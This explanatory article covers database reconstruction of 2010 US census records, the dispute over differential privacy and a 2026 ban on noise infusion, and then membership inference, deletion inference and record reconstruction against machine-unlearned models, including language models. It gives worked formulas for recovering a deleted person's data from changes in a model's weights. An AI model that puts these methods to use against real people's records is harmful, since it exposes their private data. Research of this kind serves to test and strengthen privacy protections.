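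These results divide ages into 38 groups, with single years up to 21 and then bands of mostly two to five years. Two of the tables give the exact number of men and women in each group on every block, so only race and ethnicity remain uncertain. Publishing more tables reduces that uncertainty. An earlier analysis that left out two tables about race found a single solution for 65% of blocks, and adding those tables determined the records of another 14.3 million people. The 34 tables contain only about 5 billion of the figures the Bureau published.

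An attacker may also learn something about blocks where several solutions fit. In *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics* (2023), Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues ran a randomised search many times from different starting points and ranked the resulting records by how often they appeared. Records near the top were much more likely to be real, so someone planning identity theft could start with those and ignore the rest. The attack did considerably better than guesses based only on the population from which the data came, which shows that the published figures revealed facts about particular records.

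### When a correct guess is a disclosure

The rebuilt records have no names. To add names, Abowd and colleagues matched the records by block, sex and age to a list of named people, then copied each person's race and ethnicity from the matching record. They tried two lists. The first came from marketing databases that the Bureau had bought around 2010, and only 37% of its usable entries agreed with the census on where a person lived, their sex and their age group. The second came from the census responses themselves, with race and ethnicity removed, and represented an attacker with excellent information.

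With the marketing data, the attack made 166 million matches and got race and ethnicity right in 41% of them, or 68 million. With the better list, it made 268 million matches and was right in 78% of them. The Bureau had released earlier versions of these figures to justify changing its methods for the 2020 census, and they drew several objections.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the Bureau's experiment lacked a control group. They simulated random guesses and found that a randomly chosen age and sex would match someone on the block about half the time. In their view, chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches.

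Paul Francis made a different criticism in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). He guessed that everyone belonged to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block. His method needed only a person's address, worked on tables made with the Bureau's new protections, and was about as accurate as the Bureau's attack. Francis concluded that the Bureau was counting ordinary inferences about groups as breaches of confidentiality. He did not conclude that the new tables were unsafe, since one purpose of a census is to describe neighbourhoods.

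The Bureau's figures support Francis on this point. Guessing the largest group was right for 46% of matches with the marketing data and 77% with the better list, about the same as the attack or slightly better. The national totals therefore do not show that anyone's answers leaked.

Abowd and colleagues replied that the test is whether an attacker could have drawn the same conclusion if the person had not answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people describe themselves as White. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, and the guess would be just as good without her record, so publishing the county's figures does not breach her confidentiality. The test gives a different result for the only Asian resident of a block where everyone else is White. Without his record, the tables would show no Asian residents on the block, so an attacker who identifies his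 race must have learned it from his answer.

The researchers therefore looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, who were alone there in their sex and age group, and whose block had only one solution. There were 3.4 million of them, about 1% of the population. With the better list, the attack found a matching record for 2.4 million and was right about race and ethnicity in 95% of those cases. Guessing the most common combination was right in 2.5% of cases, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up was right in 20%.

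They also objected that Ruggles and Van Riper had let one real person count as a match for several random records, which inflated the match rate from random guessing. In the critics' own tests, each record could match only once.

Muralidhar (2022) criticized the reconstruction itself, arguing in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each leads to different identities. Abowd and colleagues answered that the number of solutions matters less than how much they differ. If a few records can vary in each of many blocks, the country as a whole can have a vast number of solutions even though all the other records are fixed. The records of 97 million people are the same in every solution.

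The replies establish that the 2010 tables exposed some people, but the tables rebuild the file as it stood after swapping, and swapping protected many people. In 28% of the 3.4 million cases, the attacker found no matching record. An attacker with the marketing data would have done worse, since that list contained only 908,000 of these people, and the attack was right about 560,000 of them. Neighbours also often know a person's race and ethnicity. The researchers say that the same method could reveal an adopted child, a same-sex marriage or too many people living in a rented home, but they did not try to rebuild households.

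### Noise from the nation down to the block

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. The software counts people in detailed categories for the whole country, then for states, counties, tracts, smaller groups of blocks and single blocks, and adds random noise to the counts at every level. The noisy counts are inconsistent, and some are negative, so the software works down from the national figures. At each level it looks for whole numbers, none below zero, that add up to the figure above and stay as close as possible to the noisy counts.

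Suppose a tract has 100 residents in three blocks of 60, 38 and 2 people. The noisy counts are 101 for the tract and 58, 41 and −1 for the blocks. If the tract's figure stays at 101, the closest whole numbers that add up to it are 59, 42 and 0. The tract is off by only one person, but the smallest block now looks empty. The software measures larger areas separately, so their errors do not build up as they would if it added up the noisy block counts.

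The adjustment uses the noisy counts rather than the original answers, so it does not weaken the differential privacy guarantee. The exceptions are a few figures that the Bureau kept exact, including each state's total population, which determines its number of seats in the House of Representatives (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026).

The Bureau set the total ε for the tables used to draw voting districts at 19.61, which is a weak formal guarantee. At that ε, the limit on how much one person's record can raise the probability of an output is a factor of more than 300 million, compared with 1.65 at ε = 0.5. That limit is a worst case for an attacker who makes perfect use of every noisy count at every level. The ε is shared among many counts, so each one may still carry a lot of noise. Evidence that the system protects people in practice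 therefore has to come from attacking it.

### Swapping, suppression and the cost in accuracy

Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 system on the 2010 answers and repeated their attack. They did the same with two versions of swapping, one that moved 5% of households and one that moved 50%. The table gives the results using the better list for the 3.4 million people who stood out on their blocks.

| Method | People with a matching record | Matches with the right race and ethnicity |
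|---|---|---|
| Original 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 95% |
| 5% of households swapped | 3.19 million | 97% |
| 50% of households swapped | 2.01 million | 78% |
| 2020 system | 0.67 million | 22% |

Under the 2020 system, the attacker was about as accurate as someone guessing in proportion to the block's make-up. Swapping 5% of households at random protected people less than the Bureau's 2010 swapping, which focused on households at risk. When half of households were swapped, the attacker was still right more than three-quarters of the time, and most statistics were far less accurate than under the 2020 system.

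The team also applied the 1980 census rules for hiding cells, which would have blanked out up to 87.7% of the block tables that states need to draw districts. Even then, the result would not have been reliably safe, because the rules did not include secondary suppression.

These comparisons favour the system the Bureau had chosen, and the researchers who made them all worked for the Bureau as employees or contractors at the time. They also tested the system only against their own attack, which was designed for tables without noise. Still, the gap between 22% and 78% is large, and they published their code and much of their data for others to check.

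The protection made figures for small places much less accurate. In the file that the 2020 system produced from the 2010 answers, only 8% of records from blocks with fewer than ten people matched a real answer on sex, age group, race and ethnicity, compared with 77% in blocks with at least 1,000 people. A planner cannot rely on such data to count the children on one rural block, though the errors are smaller for a town.

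The adjustment also biases some counts. It cannot reduce a count below zero, so it tends to increase very small ones. Because the total for the larger area is fixed, these increases must be offset by decreases in places with more residents. According to Columbia Gorge News, a November 2025 analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that the noise tended to raise rural counts and lower urban ones.

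Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues studied the effect on voting districts in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021). Using a trial version of the data, they found that the system undercounted racially and politically mixed areas, could make it hard to draw districts with equal populations, and did not stop people from predicting an individual's race. Abowd and colleagues regard the last finding as a repeat of the Lincoln County mistake. On accuracy, they cite later analyses that found the final data fit for redistricting, and one that found them about as useful for it as swapped data. Ruggles judged the whole programme a failure in *When privacy protection goes wrong* (2024). Part of the dispute is how much error to accept in return for protecting a fairly small number of people, and experiments cannot settle that.

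### The 2026 order against noise

The Census Bureau had planned to keep several options open for 2030. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* listed ten ways to protect block populations, including suppression, rounding, swapping, synthetic data and noise.

On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, removed most of those options. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), bans "noise infusion" in everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, with the stated aim of providing accurate and objective information. The preferred method is coarsening, which reduces detail by rounding, grouping or using ranges. The agencies may suppress figures only as a last resort. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health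 Policy Research* (2026) pointed out that the order took effect at once, without public comment.

The ban extends beyond differential privacy because the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), published in August, also classifies record swapping and synthetic data as noise. The Bureau therefore cannot return to its 2010 methods. The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 tables will not change. The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey, is due to finish changing its methods by 2029.

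Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) reports that Ruggles thought the Bureau's efforts to replace the annual survey with fully synthetic data threatened its quality more than differential privacy did. The order also rules out that replacement.

Publishing less detail can prevent reconstruction, but small cuts would not be enough. Leaving out two tables about race only reduced the share of blocks with a single solution from 70% to 65%. The Bureau would probably have to stop publishing detailed ages for single blocks, or round the counts heavily. Rounding every count for the Alabama block to the nearest five would hide the man in his late sixties, but it would also remove almost everyone else's age from the tables. Rounding can also distort totals. If a minority group has one or two members on each of 100 blocks, every block would show zero after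 this rounding, and a mapmaker who added up the blocks would get a total of zero.

Five organisations that represent data users and population researchers warned in the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the order would lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say that it moves protection back towards the standards of 1980, which the Bureau had found insufficient in its own reconstruction work. Abowd told Michigan Public that the Bureau would have to redesign the data that states use to draw districts. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University, quoted by Aspen Public Radio (2026), fears that the Bureau may be unable to publish any data about rural communities.

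The effects may extend beyond the sensitive figures. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board began applying the order in July, and that secondary suppression spreads gaps through its tables.

A lawsuit over the 2020 methods was under way before the order. Florida residents, two Republican groups and a member of Congress challenged differential privacy and the Bureau's use of imputation, which means using statistical inference to add people it could not reach. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* sets out the history. A federal court dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. It dismissed their new complaint on 7 July because they lacked standing, the personal stake a court requires to hear a claim.

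The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, but their appeal is unlikely to settle the argument about noise. In their *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), the University of South Florida College Republicans concentrate on imputation and ask the Court to decide whether the plaintiffs have standing and how long they had to sue. The Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26-205* (2026), shows the case scheduled for the justices' conference on 13 November and no decision listed by 28 November.

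The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 so that the public can comment before the Bureau chooses a method. Before the order, it had planned to test the final design in a full rehearsal in 2028.

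## Telling from two versions of a model whose record was deleted

An attacker can give two versions of a model the same record and compare the answers, even though there are no published totals to subtract. Suppose a hospital's model estimates from a patient's record that she has a 62% chance of returning within a month. After she has her record deleted and the hospital retrains the model without it, the estimate for the same record falls to 55%. Both versions give 62% for a stranger whose record was never in the data. The fall in the patient's estimate suggests that the original model had learned from her record.

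Chen and colleagues were the first to measure how much comparing a model's versions from before and after a deletion reveals about the deleted record. In most of their tests, they deleted one record, retrained the model from scratch (exact unlearning), and gave the attacker only black-box access. Later researchers found simpler attacks, examined why some records are much more exposed than others, and showed that even a single version of the model can reveal a deletion.

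### Learning the signs of a deletion

A classifier returns a probability for each class, so querying both versions of the model about a record gives the attacker two lists of probabilities. The attacker needs a rule for deciding from these lists whether the record was deleted. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker learns the rule from imitations of the real model, called shadow models. The attacker trains a model on their own data, deletes one record and retrains. Querying both versions about that record gives an example of a deletion, and querying them about a record that neither version trained on gives an example of no deletion. With enough examples of both, the attacker trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, then applies it to the two lists from the real model.

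In the standard set-up, the attacker trained 20 imitation models on 5,000 records each and retrained each one 100 times, with a different deletion each time. Five imitation models worked about as well as 20. The attack also worked when the attacker's data came from a different source. An attack trained on Insta-NY scored an AUC of 0.944 against a decision tree trained on other records from that dataset, and 0.931 against a tree trained on a separate Los Angeles dataset. The attacker's imitation models could also be of a different type from the target. An attack that used logistic regression, a simple formula that weights a record's features, still scored 0.927 against a tree.

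The researchers tried combining the two lists by placing them side by side, subtracting one from the other, or reducing the difference to a single distance. For the hospital patient, the probabilities move from 62% and 38% to 55% and 45%, a distance of about 0.10. For the stranger, the distance is zero.

### Why the change reveals more than the answers

Some models are about as accurate on new records as on their training records, which gives the usual membership inference attack little information to use. Chen and colleagues trained one such model, a decision tree, on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's income. It correctly classified 85.3% of its training records and 83.4% of new ones.

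A single answer can be high because the record is typical of its class or because the model trained on it. Typicality affects both versions' answers about equally, so subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the effect of the deletion. On a logistic regression model trained on Insta-NY, the usual attack scored about 0.50. An attack using the two lists side by side did no better, although they contain all the information needed, while an attack using only the distance between them scored 0.97.

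When a model has memorised its training data, its answers are revealing on their own. For ResNet50, a large image classifier, placing the lists side by side gave a best score of 0.72, while no version of the difference scored above 0.60. The table gives selected results, with the best way of combining the lists for each type of model.

| Data and model | Usual attack on the original model | Attack on both versions |
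|---|---|---|
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Adult, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.505 | 0.600 |
| Adult, small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that the attack depends little on how much a model has memorised. That fits their results for the simple models but not for the six neural networks. The attack scored about 0.51 on the three networks whose accuracy on training records was within three percentage points of their accuracy on new ones. On the other three, the score rose with the gap, reaching 0.881 for DenseNet, which correctly classified 94% of its training images and 48% of new ones.

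Random variation in training probably explains the difference. Logistic regression reaches nearly the same solution each time it trains on the same data, so nearly all of the change between versions comes from the deleted record. A neural network starts from random weights, so retraining changes its predictions for every record. The effect of deleting one record among 5,000 is hard to detect among those changes unless the network had memorised that record. A provider whose network generalises well therefore has some protection against this attack, but only because of noise that the provider did not choose or measure.

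### What made the attack weaker

Deleting records in groups weakened the attack. When Chen and colleagues deleted ten of the 5,000 Insta-NY records together (0.2%), the attack's score against logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842, because each person's effect on the model mixed with those of nine others. An attacker who missed up to ten versions between their two queries faced similar interference and still scored at least 0.84. Another test deleted ten records and added ten new ones, and the score fell only to 0.940. New records should make the deleted ones harder to spot, so this smaller drop is unexpected, and the size of the grouping effect is uncertain.

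Training in shards also reduced the score. The final prediction is an average over five sub-models, and deleting a record changes only one of them, which dilutes the effect of the deletion. But each record has more influence on a sub-model trained on a fifth of the data, which partly offsets the dilution.

The researchers then tested four defences that change what the model releases or how it is trained. The figures here are for logistic regression on Insta-NY, where the attack scored about 0.97 without a defence.

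- **Showing only the most likely class and its probability** left the score at about 0.95. The attacker spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. If the top class of nine has 60%, each of the others gets 5%, and the changes in the top figure are still visible.
- **Showing only the name of the most likely class** cut the score to about 0.55 at most, since deleting one record seldom changes the predicted class. Other researchers have shown that attackers can largely recover the probabilities from such labels by asking many questions, and Chen and colleagues did not test that.
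- **Temperature scaling**, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, cut the score to between 0.61 and 0.65.
- **Training both versions with differential privacy** cut it to about 0.52 at ε = 4.64 and about 0.50 at ε = 0.7.

The test of differential privacy covered only logistic regression, because the method adds noise to each training step and a decision tree has no such steps. An ε of 4.64 is also a fairly weak guarantee. It allows one person's record to make an output up to about 100 times as likely, and the limit is higher for two releases together. The low score therefore shows that the noise defeated this attack, but the guarantee does not rule out a better one. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion inference, reconstruction, and compliance in machine (un)learning*, similarly objected to the defence tests as a whole, arguing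 that stopping one attack is far from stopping all attacks.

### Picking out the deleted record by its error

Gao and colleagues also thought the trained attack classifier explained little, because nobody could tell which feature of the answers revealed a deletion. They replaced it with a simple rule that needs no imitation models. The attacker receives two records from the original training data, knows that the developer will delete one of them, and has to say which, so a random guess is right half the time.

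The attacker computes each record's loss under both versions and chooses the record whose loss rose more. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. An attacker who doesn't have the correct answers can instead choose the record whose prediction changed more.

The change in a record's loss between the two versions is a good guide to whether it was deleted. Suppose training finds the model with the smallest total loss on its data, so the original model is the best for all 1,000 records and the unlearned model is the best for the remaining 999. The total loss on those 999 records therefore cannot rise after the deletion. Say it falls by 2. The deleted record's loss must then rise by at least 2, because otherwise the unlearned model would have a smaller total loss on all 1,000 records than the original model, which is impossible. The average loss of the other records falls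 by about 0.002.

The argument does not rule out a large rise for some retained record, and developers rarely train neural networks to the smallest possible loss. The experiments again showed the split between simple models and networks. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each model, retraining from scratch each time. On data about 442 people with diabetes, the loss rule picked the deleted record 99.8% of the time for linear regression and 72.2% for a neural network. On four classification datasets, it was right in 69% to 88% of trials for logistic regression and 54% to 93% for neural networks. Without the correct answers, the figure for neural networks fell to between 51% and 68%.

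Decision trees revealed the deleted record in every trial, with or without the correct answers. This is partly because a tree sorts records into final groups and predicts from the training records in each group. If eight of the ten records in a group are cancer cases, the tree gives that group an 80% chance of cancer. Deleting one of those cases leaves seven out of nine, which lowers the prediction to about 78%. Predictions for other groups stay the same unless the tree changes shape. The attacker is in effect comparing two editions of a table to find the cell that changed.

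The rules also worked on larger image classifiers. Gao and colleagues deleted 100 images at a time from training sets of 15,000 to 29,540 and compared each deleted image with 100 retained ones. The attack identified the deleted image in most pairs and did better than ordinary membership inference on the two images.

A real attacker rarely knows that one of two particular people has left the data. With a long list of candidates, even an attack with a high average score produces many false leads. If its AUC is 0.983 and the list includes 5,000 people who were never in the data, about 85 of them will, on average, rank above the person who left. The danger is greater for someone the attacker already suspects of having left, such as a patient who has complained publicly about the hospital.

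Gao and colleagues tried to conceal whose record was deleted, but not the deletion itself. They compare this to a document with blacked-out passages, where readers can see that text was removed but not what it said. They also tried to recover the content of deleted records, which is harder than choosing between candidates.

### Why average scores can mislead

After approximate unlearning, the adjusted model may still contain traces of the deleted record. Developers often check for these by running a membership inference attack on the unlearned model alone and reporting its average success. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argued in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that these checks make unlearning look safer than it is, because they apply one rule to every record.

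Suppose a classifier gives a clear photo of a dog a 99% probability of being a dog, whether or not the photo was in its training data. For a blurred photo, models that never trained on it give about 62%, while models that trained on it and then unlearned it give about 88%. An attacker who treats any probability above 85% as a sign of training will always flag the clear photo. If the model under attack gives the blurred photo 83%, the attacker will miss it, although 83% is much closer to 88% than to 62%.

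Hayes and colleagues' attack, U-LiRA, makes a separate rule for each record. The attacker trains many imitation models that included the record and then unlearned it, and many that never included it. For each model, they rescale the probability w of the correct answer to log(w/(1 − w)) and fit a bell curve to each set of results. If o is the rescaled answer from the real model, the estimated probability that it trained on the record and then unlearned it is

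p = f_unlearned(o) / (f_unlearned(o) + f_never(o)),

where f_unlearned and f_never are the heights of the two curves at o. For the blurred photo, the curves centre on 2.0 and 0.5 after rescaling. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, an answer of 83% becomes 1.6 and gives p of about 0.89.

To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos. They ran unlearning on each classifier 40 times, each time removing a different set of 200 photos of one class. This gave them, for every photo in that class, 128 imitation models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. Before unlearning, both the average attack and U-LiRA were right more than 78% of the time. Two of the best unlearning methods brought the average attack below 55%, which looks close to guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two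 to three times as large. For example, if the average attack was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right 58% to 62% of the time.

Every unlearning method the researchers tested made some of the deleted photos easier to identify than before. When they trained on and unlearned one photo 100 times, changing only the order of the training data, U-LiRA failed to identify it in ten runs. A provider therefore cannot tell from one test run how well it has protected a particular person.

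Hayes and colleagues found worse results on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They trained it further on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 of their own: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts, such as a named woman's salary, and 100 false answers to simple questions. They then tried to make the model unlearn each group with two common methods. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private facts and the false answers.

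The random strings showed that unlearning can also go too far. Under one method they were hardest to identify after two rounds of unlearning, but by the tenth round they were as easy to identify as before unlearning began, because the model now rated them as far less likely than an untrained model would. Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each string at the right moment, but U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time, partly because unlearning some strings kept affecting the others.

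U-LiRA assumes an attacker who knows the training method, has similar data and has the computing power to train many imitation models. The researchers acknowledge that few real attackers meet these conditions, but argue that a privacy test should still come as close as possible to the strongest attack. They also found that the average attack ranked unlearning methods in a similar order, so it remains useful for comparing methods with less computation.

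### Choosing the records that are hardest to forget

U-LiRA tested randomly chosen photos, most of which a model barely memorises. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead tested the records that ordinary membership inference identifies most easily. They mixed 600 of these vulnerable records with 600 well-protected ones and measured the success of their attack, RULI, only on the vulnerable ones.

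RULI also differs from U-LiRA in comparing models that unlearned the target record with models that unlearned only other records. In U-LiRA, the imitation models that never saw the record have not been through unlearning. This matters because an unlearned model has usually unlearned other people's records too, which alters its answers about everyone. RULI needs only 90 imitation models because it rotates records through different roles.

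Naderloui and colleagues report the share of deleted records that the attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of the records that were never in the data. This measure suits an attacker who wants to be nearly certain about a few people. The attack found 7% of random records and 22.75% of vulnerable records hidden among protected ones when they tested it on an unlearning method that raises the model's error on the deleted data and then briefly retrains it on the rest. At the higher rate, if equal numbers of people had been in and out of the data, about 96% of those flagged would have been deleted. The attack's AUC was only 0.76, so the average again understated the risk to the most exposed records.

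These percentages are rough because they come from a single run with a few hundred records, in which a 1% error rate means two or three false alarms. A comparison with U-LiRA, which averages ten runs, is more reliable. The researchers used their own version of U-LiRA against SCRUB, an unlearning method that pushes the model's predictions for deleted records away from the original ones.

| Attack | Random records of one class | Vulnerable records among protected ones |
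|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | 1.13% | 8.6% |
| RULI | 1.7% | 11.8% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing different records, since U-LiRA found almost eight times as many deletions when tested on the vulnerable ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that unlearning methods fail on these records because the methods process deletions in small batches and average the adjustments, so an adjustment that suits the protected records is too weak for a strongly memorised one in the same batch. The problem also affects language models. RULI found up to 54% of the seven-word sequences that one model had unlearned, at the same 1% error rate.

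The unlearning method that best resisted RULI removes small weights from the network and then retrains it on the remaining data. With this method, RULI found only 1.9% of the vulnerable records. But the network's accuracy on the vulnerable records that stayed in the data was 45%, compared with 96% for a fully retrained model.

Hayes's and Naderloui's groups gave their attackers only the unlearned model. Exact unlearning passes such a test by definition, but Chen and colleagues' attack scored 0.983 on logistic regression when the attacker could compare the fully retrained model with the original.

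### Odd answers from a single version

An attacker can detect a deletion in a language model without an old version of it or any imitation models, because approximate unlearning often leaves the model with odd behavior, such as refusing to discuss a person or repeating the same phrase. Researchers sometimes call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house drew attention to it.

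Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured the effect for eleven unlearning methods on a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. Each model was trained on the authors and then unlearned about a tenth of them. The attacker asked about the unlearned authors and about new fictional ones that had never been in the data. Using only the text of the replies, the attacker scored each one for how much it resembled "I don't know" and how often it repeated itself.

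A fully retrained model gave an AUC of about 0.5, because both groups of authors were equally unfamiliar to it. Some unlearned models gave odder answers about the invented authors than about the unlearned ones, but an attacker who discovers this can reverse the rule. With the rule reversed for those models, the AUC for the eleven unlearned models ranged from 0.60 to 0.87. Among models trained to answer "I don't know", larger ones were easier to detect. The score on the test for refusals was 0.61 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.88 for one with eight billion.

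Two other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning leaves lasting "fingerprints" in a language model's behaviour and internal representations. (They are not the Chen and colleagues of the 2020 attack.) In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker may work out what a developer chose to remove even if the model no longer reproduces it. They say this can expose both sensitive training data and the developer's internal policies.

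Having both versions makes detection much easier. Tiwary and colleagues compared how probable each answer was under the original and unlearned models, so that providers could check that a deletion had worked. On the eight-billion-parameter model, this separated unlearned answers from retained ones with an AUC above 0.96 for nine of the eleven methods. They chose the best of four measures for each method after seeing the results, which an outside attacker could not do, but anyone who held both models could run much the same test.

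To hide the odd answers, the researchers have the original model write each reply and use the unlearned model as a filter. If a reply is much more likely under the original model than under the unlearned one, the system rejects it and tries again without the same words. With the filter, the attacker's score was between 0.11 and 0.15 away from 0.5 for every method. The filter helped the worst methods most and did nothing for the two that had been hardest to detect. The provider also keeps using a model trained on the data the person asked it to delete. The researchers warn that releasing the weights of such a system would carry severe privacy risks.

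### Attacks on live services

Chen et al. and Gao et al. trained all the models they attacked, and neither reports attacking a deployed service. The single-version experiments also used the researchers' own copies of models. In a close parallel on a live service, a 2016 study identified people who had asked Google to delist search results.

An attacker who can only use the model through an API must have asked about the right person before the deletion and saved the answer, because they cannot query the old version afterwards. Providers also change their models for other reasons, and a new training method or a large batch of new data could change the answers far more than one person's record does. Attacks that use imitation models depend on copying these changes, so an attacker who does not know what else the provider altered will have learned the wrong signs. Someone who downloaded the weights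 of both versions can test any number of names at any time, including those of people they had never heard of when the old version came out.

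## Rebuilding a deleted record from the change in a model

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a record the attacker already has. An attacker with white-box access to a simple model before and after a deletion can calculate what the deleted record contained without starting from any record. For linear regression, the calculation is only a little harder than subtracting two payroll totals.

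Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each of a record's features by a weight and adding up the results. If x is the list of features and b is the list of weights, the prediction is x·b. One feature equals 1 for every record, and its weight is the intercept. Training finds the weights that minimize the total squared difference between the predictions and the true outcomes, y.

### The algebra of one deletion

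Two sets of totals determine the best weights. One, called C, is a square table with a row and a column for each feature, and each cell holds the sum over all records of the row's feature times the column's feature. The other, s, lists the sum of each feature times the outcome. The weights of the original model, b_old, satisfy the normal equations:

C b_old = s.

Deleting the record (x, y) takes its own products out of both totals. If xxᵀ is the table of products of that record's features with each other, the retrained weights b_new satisfy

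(C − xxᵀ) b_new = s − yx.

Subtracting this equation from the one above and rearranging gives

C(b_old − b_new) = (y − x·b_new) x.

The bracket on the right is a single unknown number, the new model's error on the deleted record, and it multiplies each of the record's features. The constant feature is 1, so its entry on the right-hand side equals the error. Dividing the other entries by the error gives the other features, and adding the new model's prediction for the record to the error gives y.

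Take four records with one feature each: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7). The best line has slope 2.2 and intercept −0.8. After the developer deletes (3, 7) and retrains, the line has slope 1 and intercept 0, so the weights have changed by (1.2, −0.8). The table C contains 14 (the sum of the squared features), 6 (the sum of the features, which appears twice) and 4 (the number of records). Multiplying gives

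(14 × 1.2 − 6 × 0.8, 6 × 1.2 − 4 × 0.8) = (12, 4).

The feature is 12/4 = 3. The new line predicts 3 for it and is wrong by 4, so the outcome was 7.

If the constant is the only feature, the model is an average and C is the number of records. The firm with eight staff had average pay of 51,500 before one of them left and about 51,571 afterwards. The formula gives 8 × (51,500 − 51,571.43) = −571.43, and adding this to the new average gives the leaver's pay, 51,000.

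Deleting a record does not change the weights if the new model predicts that record perfectly. If the fourth record had been (3, 3), the line would have been the same with or without it, and comparing the two versions would have revealed nothing about it.

### What the attacker has to guess

An outsider does not have C, because it is a total over private records. Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records of the same kind. Suppose the attacker's public records have the features 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table computed from these records contains 30, 10, 10 and 5, and multiplying it by the change in weights gives (28, 8). The attacker divides 28 by 8 and estimates the deleted record's feature as 3.5, when it was actually 3. The error comes from the difference in spread between the public and private records, and it shrinks as the two groups become larger and more alike.

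The attacker can recover the features without matching the size of the private dataset. With a public sample twice as large, every cell of the table roughly doubles and the result is about (24, 8), which still gives 3 after division. Recovering y also requires a rough idea of how many records the developer used, because an attacker who used the 8 without scaling it down would calculate 8 + 3 = 11 instead of 7.

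Developers often use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of C and leaves the rest of the algebra unchanged. An outsider rarely knows the constant, so Bertran and colleagues' attack assumes it is zero.

### Income records after full retraining

Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on data from the 2018 American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas, using models that predict people's income. They divided each dataset into private records for training and public ones for the attacker. They then deleted each private record in turn, retrained the model from scratch and tried to rebuild the record.

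They scored the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They compared the attack with two simpler guesses, the average public record and the public record whose prediction had changed most. The attack on ridge regression rebuilt the deleted records almost perfectly in all three states and did far better than either guess.

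An ordinary privacy test would have found little risk in these models. They explained only 28% to 35% of the variation in income, and a strong membership inference attack that used 64 imitation models did little better than guessing. Because the researchers fully retrained the models, the reconstruction attack did not depend on traces of the deleted record in the new model.

### The change as a gradient

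Few other models have a formula for their best weights, so Bertran and colleagues extended the attack with an approximation that uses gradients. The gradient of a record's loss gives how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases. When training has minimized the total loss, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, since otherwise a small adjustment to the parameters would reduce the total. If g is the deleted record's gradient, the gradients of the remaining records must add up to −g.

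After the deletion, the old parameters are no longer the best for the remaining records. Newton's method estimates how far the best parameters have moved from the gradient and the curvature H, a table that shows how the remaining records' gradients change as the parameters move. The estimate is

b_new ≈ b_old + H⁻¹g, and so H(b_old − b_new) ≈ −g.

An attacker who can estimate H from public data can therefore recover the deleted record's gradient from the change in the parameters. For linear regression the result is exact. In the four-record example, H is the table for the three remaining records (5, 3, 3 and 3), apart from a factor of 2 that cancels out. Multiplying this table by the change in weights gives (3.6, 1.2). Dividing 3.6 by 1.2 gives the deleted record's feature, again 3, and 1.2 is the old line's error on that record.

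In a linear classifier, which has a separate set of weights for each class, the gradient for each class's weights is a scaled copy of the record's features. The scale factor is the probability the model gave that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. If a model gives a picture of trousers probabilities of 0.2 for shirt, 0.5 for trousers and 0.3 for coat, the factors are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. Only the correct class has a negative factor, so the attacker learns the label as well as the features.

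For logistic regression and a related classifier, the support vector machine, the approximation made the reconstructed income records less accurate, but many were still very close to the originals. The attack was weakest against support vector machines that used extra features calculated from the original ones, where it did about as well as picking the public record whose prediction had changed most.

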